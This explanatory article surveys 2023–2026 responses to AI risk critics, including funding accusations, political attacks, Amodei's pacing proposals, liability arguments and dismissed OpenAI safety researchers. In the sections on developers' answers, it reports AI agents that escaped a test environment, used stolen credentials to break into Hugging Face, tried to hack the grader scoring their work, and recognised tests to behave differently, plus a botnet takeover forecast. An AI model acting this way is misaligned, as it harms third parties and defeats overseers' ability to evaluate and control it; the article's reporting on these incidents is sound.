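# Responses to AI risk critics, including claims that rivals fund them

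## Who warns about AI risk, and what kinds of answer do they get?

AI risk critics criticise the companies that build artificial intelligence, or the governments that set policy for it, because of the harm AI may do. Some fear human extinction, while others fear for their jobs, worry about what chatbots do to their children, or object to a data center near their home. AI risk skeptics think the warnings, especially those of catastrophe, are wrong or exaggerated. Much of the dispute is about the harm itself, but a good part of it is about money. A hidden-funding claim is an allegation that someone voices a concern because an undisclosed or self-interested payer wants them to. Since 2023, people have made such claims about nearly every group that warns about AI.

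The AI safety debate has more than two camps. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, described a range of competing voices and ideologies. People who worry about AI often agree on little else.

### The critics

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for the methods behind today's AI, have campaigned on its dangers since 2023. Hinton left Google that year to do so. Many less famous researchers agree with them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026), a blogger who sympathises with the AI safety movement, cited a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%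 or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. A survey of opinion can't settle how large the danger is, but this one shows that the worry is common among people who aren't paid by AI companies.

Other warnings come from inside the laboratories. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although by Alexander's account the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". His complaint was narrower than that phrase suggests. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but not fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought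 private companies should not be making such decisions alone. Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

Nonprofits also warn about AI risk. The Center for AI Safety organised the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode, a small advocacy group, helped draft SB 53, a California AI safety law, and publicly opposed OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company.

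The heads of the AI companies are the most unusual people on the list. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the industry to slow down. These men build and sell the technology they warn about, so they are both critics and targets of criticism, and people on all sides of the debate are suspicious of them.

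Ordinary citizens are the largest and least organised group. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centers in their communities. Few of these opponents belong to an AI safety organisation, and many may never have heard of one.

### What they are worried about

At least five concerns travel under the one heading of AI risk:

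- Loss of control: future systems that people cannot stop, with extinction as the worst case.
- Dangerous capabilities in present systems, such as hacking.
- Everyday harms, among them lost jobs, biased decisions and cheating at school.
- Data centers, with their demand for power and their effect on electricity bills.
- Corporate power: who owns the technology, who decides how fast it moves, and whom those people answer to.

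Each of these five concerns needs its own evidence. A study of electricity prices, for example, can't show whether a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would obey instructions. People still conflate the concerns when they argue. In posts on 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against "AI and Data Centers", as though people who fear human extinction and people who don't want a substation nearby were one movement.

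*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, blamed Americans' doubts about AI on donors who pay for warnings about "Godlike" AI. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China but only 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. His explanation works only if the donors' warnings are what bothers the public. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the donors' subject. Adelstein gave no figures for this, but Sacks would still need to show that the warnings caused the difference. Critics of AI can make a similar mistake when they cite opposition to data centers as public support for halting advanced AI.

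### Five kinds of answer

One answer is to accept the concern and propose measures. In his essay, Amodei asked the leading companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models and to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. But in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) judged the proposals relatively toothless and found no substantive indication that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

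Skeptics who dispute the evidence address the concern on its merits and reject it. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has described the risks of AI as overblown, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). LeCun, the third of the Turing Award winners, isn't worried either. Huang sells the chips AI runs on and LeCun runs an AI company, but these interests don't refute their views, just as a grant doesn't refute a critic's. The reasons given are what matter in this kind of answer, and calling the risks "overblown" isn't a reason by itself.

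Some people accept the risk but rank another one higher. According to Coxon, researchers inside the laboratories who continue work they consider hazardous do so because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. On this view, AI would be more dangerous in less careful hands. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) instead ranks secrecy and concentration as the greatest risks, and blames the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make both worse.

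Attacks on a critic's character or affiliation don't address the critic's concern. Trump accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'", according to an AFP report published by RTL Today (*Truth Social posts*, 2026). Around the same time, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and some of its donors fund AI safety work. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from this period and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", "doomer" being a mostly pejorative word for someone who expects a catastrophe. Another was that existing liability law can serve in place of new regulation, which is a respectable policy argument. Johnston, an activist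 whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, searched by keyword for accounts that pushed these themes, so his collection can show what those accounts posted and when, but not how common such views are.

The last kind of answer is that the critic speaks because of money, or the prospect of it. This resembles an attack on the critic's affiliation, but it is a factual claim that somebody could check.

In practice, replies combine these kinds of answer. Within one day, Trump called the danger a hoax, insulted Amodei and argued that limits on AI would please only China.

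### Four alleged payers

During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported that OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary wanted to know whether the nonprofits' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". The groups deny any ties to Musk or Meta.

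Sacks calls the philanthropic network that funds work on AI risk a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relies on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors in effective altruism. She named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. It gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and is now called Coefficient Giving. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wants AI's benefits.

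Some warnings come from the AI companies themselves, and critics answer that these serve the companies' own interests. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the firms under it, for example through rules that only large companies can afford to follow. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti 2025) summarized the charge as the claim that talk of AI safety is a commercial tactic of one company in the race. Alexander, who rejects the idea, found two other versions of it, that companies advertise their product by calling it dangerously clever and that talk of extinction draws attention away from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use. Some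 on the left are suspicious too. Josh Marshall, a liberal editor, raised the question openly in Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, and Legum's word "smokescreen" implies a similar suspicion.

Some people blame a foreign state for opposition to data centers. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May 2026 that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", meaning political spending by groups that don't have to name their donors. Others named China. The theory appeals to people partly because public opinion changed so quickly. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cited two polls by the news site Heatmap. In August 2025 registered voters were evenly split on having a data center near them, and by the following May 71% were against it. Masley still thinks the evidence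 of Chinese involvement is weak, and Brumfiel found little direct evidence that China pays American activists.

These accounts are hard to reconcile, and several of them appeared within days of Coxon's resignation. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, reported the theory that Anthropic and OpenAI gain from public alarm because it brings regulation that keeps out newcomers. Musk called the affair a "psy op" that someone had spent a long time preparing. Parker Thayer, a researcher, saw it as a well-funded publicity operation to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts tied the alarm to the election season and to the threat from open-source AI.

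Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would entrench it, while Trump now asked why its leaders would want rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". These accusations conflict, because the same regulation cannot both entrench Anthropic and destroy the industry. Thayer connected some of the claims about funding by noting that Moskovitz and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, who both fund AI safety groups, also invest in Anthropic. The same person may therefore be both a philanthropic and a corporate funder, which is a real overlap of interests. The rest of Thayer's case was that the accounts of well-known "AI doomers" spread Coxon's posts in the first minutes, but people who already agreed with Coxon would have done that unpaid. Musk said on a podcast the following Monday that when so many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think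 we should believe them".

### What "funded" can mean

Some of the confusion comes from the word "funded". It can mean an open grant that both donor and recipient acknowledge, or a secret payment, which is what Burgum alleged. It can also mean that the payer decides what the critic says or when.

Any of these can occur without the others. A researcher with a public grant may write things that annoy the donor, and an unpaid volunteer may repeat an ally's talking points word for word. Some of the denials are useful because they distinguish between these senses. Nathan Calvin of Encode said of Musk, in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him", which denies payment and conversation separately. Gabi Finlayson, whose Utah consultancy the investor Kevin O'Leary had accused of working for China, told Brumfiel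 that nobody pays the firm to make any content, which denies direction as well as payment.

Accusers often prove that a funder openly made a grant, then speak as if they had proved that the funder directed the recipient. Weiss-Blatt found a billion dollars in grants, but Sacks's phrase "propaganda money" is a claim about what the grants bought, and that needs separate evidence.

### Timeline

- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement. On the same day the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raises the question of a marketing ploy.
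- 9 April 2025: In counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) accuses him of continued attacks on the company and of a "fake takeover bid".
- 14–15 October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering. A day later, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) puts the number of subpoenaed nonprofits at seven or more.
- November 2025: Sacks blames public distrust of AI on money from effective altruism.
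- 10 June 2026: OpenAI announces a ban on a cluster of probably Chinese accounts that had posed as Americans and posted against data centers, with little effect.
- July 2026: OpenAI models attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. More than 1,000 laboratory employees endorse the idea of pacing AI development.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier"; Altman and Musk soon voice support for the idea.
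- 14 September 2026: Trump calls the danger of an AI takeover a hoax.
- 29 September 2026: AI executives meet Trump at the White House.
- 3 November 2026: Americans vote in the midterm elections, after a campaign in which data centers had become a major issue.

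## How have developers and officials answered the warnings themselves?

Most of the main substantive answers came within three weeks in September 2026, but the events that prompted them began in July. That month, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. Also in July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted slowing down to be an option because each company and country is under heavy pressure not to do it alone. They weren't yet asking anyone to slow down.

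### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September brought the argument to a much larger public. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that his complaints about his two employers differed. He wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." So he was predicting the effect of incentives and did not accuse Anthropic of a particular breach. He had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares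 would have vested, though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that other researchers had resigned with much the same message. This time, colleagues who were still in their jobs agreed in public. Evan Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

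Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed on 12 September that the industry had to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is unusually specific for the debate, and people will be able to check it by September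 2027.

His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would work inside each company with employee-like access, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He said this would need government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Training would continue throughout, but companies would take the time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it.

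Amodei said he hadn't wanted this earlier because a pause in 2023 "made little sense". He argued that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared it to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways people can study, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

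Sam Altman of OpenAI supported pacing that weekend, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He asked for government help with international coordination. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Elon Musk also responded favourably. Karpf, who has criticised technology executives' manifestos for years, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but objected to Amodei being in charge of the remedy. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf saw no reason to let the industry police itself. This objection applies even if Amodei is sincere.

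In social media posts on Monday 14 September, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles and put him on speakerphone. Trump promised the audience that "the robots will not be taking over", Basu reported, and the two men agreed that there was too much alarmism about AI.

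Trump's posts contain an argument as well as insults. He wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. ABC News noted that the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its advanced models. These episodes show that a president can act against an AI company without a new law. But officials can act only on what they know, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing. Amodei's evaluators are meant to fill that gap in officials' knowledge, which would also help a strong president.

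Two weeks later Trump accepted something close to them. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing" that include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility". Amodei called the accord only "a start". The same day Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He had not withdrawn the word "hoax", although the controls he accepted make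 little sense if AI poses no risk.

### The race with China

Trump's main practical argument is that a slowdown would waste America's lead over China. Amodei stated it best in his January essay, eight months before he called for pacing. In a passage that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, and that if companies in every democracy slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because the technology has enormous economic and military value and nobody could enforce a deal. The reader replied that the difficulty of cooperating on a slowdown may be as hard to predict as the difficulty of aligning AI, so it is odd for Amodei to be confident about the first when he is so uncertain about the second.

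Amodei has since changed part of his position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he now thinks democracies can slow down somewhat and keep their lead if the United States maintains export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who usually wants stricter measures than Amodei, agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

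The strength of the argument about China therefore depends on how much a measure would reduce the lead, which varies a great deal. Having evaluators in the building causes little delay, so the argument hardly applies. A binding limit on the speed of research could cause months of delay, so the argument is a serious objection unless China accepts a limit too. Coxon thought that talk of rivals sometimes became "excessive paranoia of China" and helped to justify pressing ahead. Marks's point about control also matters here, because being first to build a system is worth little if nobody can reliably direct it.

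China's intentions remain unclear, and no one can know whether it would refuse a limit on AI development until someone seriously proposes one. Euronews' *Enter the Hoax Buster* (2026) reported that Europe and China were both calling for guardrails in mid-September, but a government can do that and still build as fast as before. When President Xi Jinping visited that month, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump then turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

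### Is liability law enough?

Some people accept that AI can do harm but say that existing law deals with it. Under ordinary tort law, a company that fails to take reasonable care pays for the resulting damage. Courts judge what happened, so nobody has to predict which safeguards a new technology will need. The company, which knows its systems best, has a reason to find the cheapest precaution that works.

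*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, argues that liability works better than regulation when firms understand the risks better than regulators do. Regulation works better when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it might never face a lawsuit, for instance because victims can't trace the harm to its source. Administrative costs also tend to favour liability, because courts are needed only when something goes wrong.

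AI companies fit both halves of this analysis. They know far more about their models than any regulator, which favours liability, but the worst harms exceed anything they could pay. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so it might just survive paying for the damage from Amodei's botnet, but no court would exist to hear a claim after human extinction. A company that can lose at most its own value has too little reason to avoid a loss many times larger. Mowshowitz likewise wrote that the incentives "do not line up".

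In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei asks for regulation in addition to product liability, and says that a company that complies with an AI law should still be liable for harm if it fails to take reasonable care. People who say liability is enough have a good case for everyday harms, where victims can sue and companies can pay, but a poor one for catastrophic harms.

### Did earlier predictions of disaster fail?

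When Trump suggested that the people who want AI guardrails had also warned about climate change, he was using the old argument that they have raised false alarms before. Climate change is a bad example because the warming is real, but there are better ones. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The companies did not pause, and no catastrophe followed.

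Amodei (2026) partly agrees. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was inevitable.

Three years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against most of the warnings, because most gave probabilities and few gave dates. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% within a decade, which is close to Hubinger's view, would put the risk at about 1% a year if we assume for simplicity that it is the same every year. That person would have seen a 97% chance of three years without a catastrophe, only slightly less than the 100%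 expected by someone who sees no risk at all. The three years do count against anyone who said that models of the GPT-4 generation were themselves a mortal danger.

Some of the milder predictions have also come true. Critics had long said that models would learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them, and Coxon calls this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

### Do current systems lack what a takeover needs?

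Yann LeCun objects to the warnings partly because of how today's AI works. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that intelligent behaviour needs an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He said large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, had none of these or only primitive forms of them, and that making the models bigger would not supply them. He also rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would want power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave social animals their drive to dominate, and that a machine would have no such drive unless its designers put one in.

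Evidence from 2026 weighs against the claims about reasoning and planning. OpenAI briefed reporters in September on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out a coordinated, multi-stage attack. LeCun could still be right that language models understand the physical world poorly, but attacking computers does not require much such understanding.

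The standard reply to the argument about motives is that an AI system can take what belongs to others without wishing to dominate anyone, because doing so can be a useful step towards almost any goal. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents broke into the servers to get information they needed for a task. This is why researchers worry even about systems with ordinary instructions.

LeCun's side still has a good point about scale. Breaking into one company's servers is far from holding power against people trying to take it back, and the agents did little economic damage. Amodei accepts this, since his forecast is about a future swarm with "greater *capabilities*". The two men mostly disagree about how large the remaining gap is and how quickly developers will close it. If recursive self-improvement is real, what models couldn't do in 2024 is a poor guide to what they can do in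 2027.

### Will institutions set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a more moderate answer in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. But they argue that its effects depend on people and organisations changing how they work, which takes much longer than training a model. They see a growing gap between AI's strong performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended work, where a computer can't. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. They want better institutions and, above all, societies that can absorb shocks, which they consider the most neglected defence.

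This is probably the strongest of the skeptical positions, because it can hold even when AI progresses rapidly. It explains why a model can astonish mathematicians while most offices carry on much as before. It applies less well to two things critics fear. An attacker doesn't have to wait for institutions to adopt anything. Hugging Face, for example, never chose to let OpenAI's agents in. And AI research happens inside a few companies that adopt their own tools at once, so they face little of the delay that a hospital or a ministry does. Kapoor and Narayanan are known for an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed wrote in October that "AI is not a normal technology".

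The two sides differ less in practice than that sentence suggests. Stronger institutions take time to build, and Amodei wants pacing in order to gain more time.

### Can better AI solve the problem?

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic answer that capability and safety don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions more often, though the consequences are worse when they don't. They also hope that stronger models will work out how to make later ones safe. Pachocki made this case in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned, but he added that racing towards self-improving AI was risky, and he favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules.

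In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the size of the risks depends on the choices developers and societies make, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He also says a careful company at the front can lead others to be more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

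Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers would make things worse, but complains that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it. Amodei admits that a company that races to set a good example also speeds up everyone else. Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to solve this problem, says that no plan for superintelligence exists yet. One may turn up in time, but "very small" is a hope about work that nobody has done.

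### Pauses, codes and disclosures

OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public model. It told reporters this on the day Coxon resigned. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats, according to which OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by late October. The lawmakers asked it to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place. On the same day, OpenAI reported that it had tested its new monitoring on the records of the Hugging Face attack, and that the monitoring had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, though an attack is easier to catch when you already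 know about it.

The House Democrats also raised a report by *The New York Times* that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives, months before the attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is right, competitive pressure had already had the effect at OpenAI that Coxon feared it would have at Anthropic.

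Neither company has been very open with Congress. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in asking both for information about their incidents. On 2 September his office (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026) announced that neither had met the transparency standard the members had asked for. Casar (2026) told Amodei that Anthropic had withheld the logs and had not said how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. Ten days later Amodei published his essay. Anthropic has since started to carry out its main promise by working with embedded evaluators. But even evaluators who see everything can't substitute for answering legislators' questions unless they are free to publish what they find.

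Both companies were also raising money. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic outlined a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. Securities law requires companies to disclose their risks before they sell shares to the public, which is a simpler explanation for the prospectus warning than critics' view that such warnings are marketing.

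Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models on the day of Trump's posts. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, published in *THE Journal* that month, the code requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so the code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave.

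### Staff who object

How a company treats critics from its own staff is a useful test of whether it means what it says, because they know the most and have the most to lose. OpenAI did badly on this test in 2024. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested shares, which for many were most of what they owned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

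Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he was embarrassed, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company papers that bore his signature and allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. His signature weakens his claim that he had not known, though it doesn't prove that he had read the papers closely. OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard departure papers and released most former employees from it.

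In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking to be able to raise concerns inside the companies and in public without fear of retaliation. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. The journalist Casey Newton was sympathetic, but wrote in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the signatories called OpenAI reckless and gave few details. They blamed confidentiality agreements, which is plausible, but outsiders could not judge the charge without those details. In July, Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI* reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange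 Commission, the US financial regulator, and that five senators had written to Altman about safety.

In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported that the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and that she called the allegation "absolutely false".

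Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three safety researchers named in the House Democrats' letter. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang had coined the word "pacing" in its current sense. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who said Altman was calling for a slowdown while "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe".

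OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

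The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that before the firings staff could "disagree openly" and were encouraged to consult independent safety organisations. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now a reason for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

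The evidence made public by late October did not settle who was right. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but so do many people who have nothing to hide. A company is entitled to protect valuable secrets, and researchers can break a rule without meaning any harm. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the three disclosed. Casar and his colleagues asked the company what it was and why it was a reason for dismissal, and set a deadline of 13 November. If OpenAI has also dismissed people outside the safety teams for similar messages, its account becomes much more believable.

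The dismissals can do damage even if OpenAI's account is true. Outside evaluators depend on employees speaking frankly, and employees who saw METR's main contact lose his job may well say less. At Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon under their own names while they still worked there. The cases aren't quite alike, because Hubinger and Marks gave opinions, while OpenAI accuses its researchers of mishandling information.

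## What does research on dismissal strategies show?

Historians know more about how the tobacco industry responded to inconvenient warnings than about how any other industry did, because lawsuits forced cigarette makers to release their files. Most later research on such responses, including research on AI, uses tobacco as its model.

### Tobacco and oil

In 1952 *Reader's Digest* published an article on the link between smoking and lung cancer, and demand for cigarettes soon fell. The companies responded in 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility" and set up a committee to pay independent scientists. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the committee spent the money. By 1986 its successor could truthfully cite more than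 $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. But the people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, refused any proposal that acknowledged the danger of smoking. They preferred research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

The companies also targeted their critics' funding. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds worked with politicians on wording for a federal spending bill that would have cut off funds to Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed them.

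The best-known account of these strategies is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. For tobacco, they used an archive of millions of pages of memos, letters and minutes, most of which lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release. In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published studies and concluded that they tended to confirm the link between smoking and cancer. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". Historians can use these files to compare what a company knew in a given year with what it told its customers. A federal judge made the same comparison in 2006 and ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

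Oreskes and Conway then followed a few physicists from the debate over tobacco to those over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. One was Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who had directed a $45 million research programme for R.J. Reynolds. In 1996 he accused the climate scientist Benjamin Santer of corrupting a United Nations report, but Santer had edited his chapter in response to reviewers, as the rules required. Oreskes and Conway wrote the standard work on industry-funded doubt, yet they explain the physicists' actions only partly by money. They argue that these men were Cold War anti-communists who saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism.

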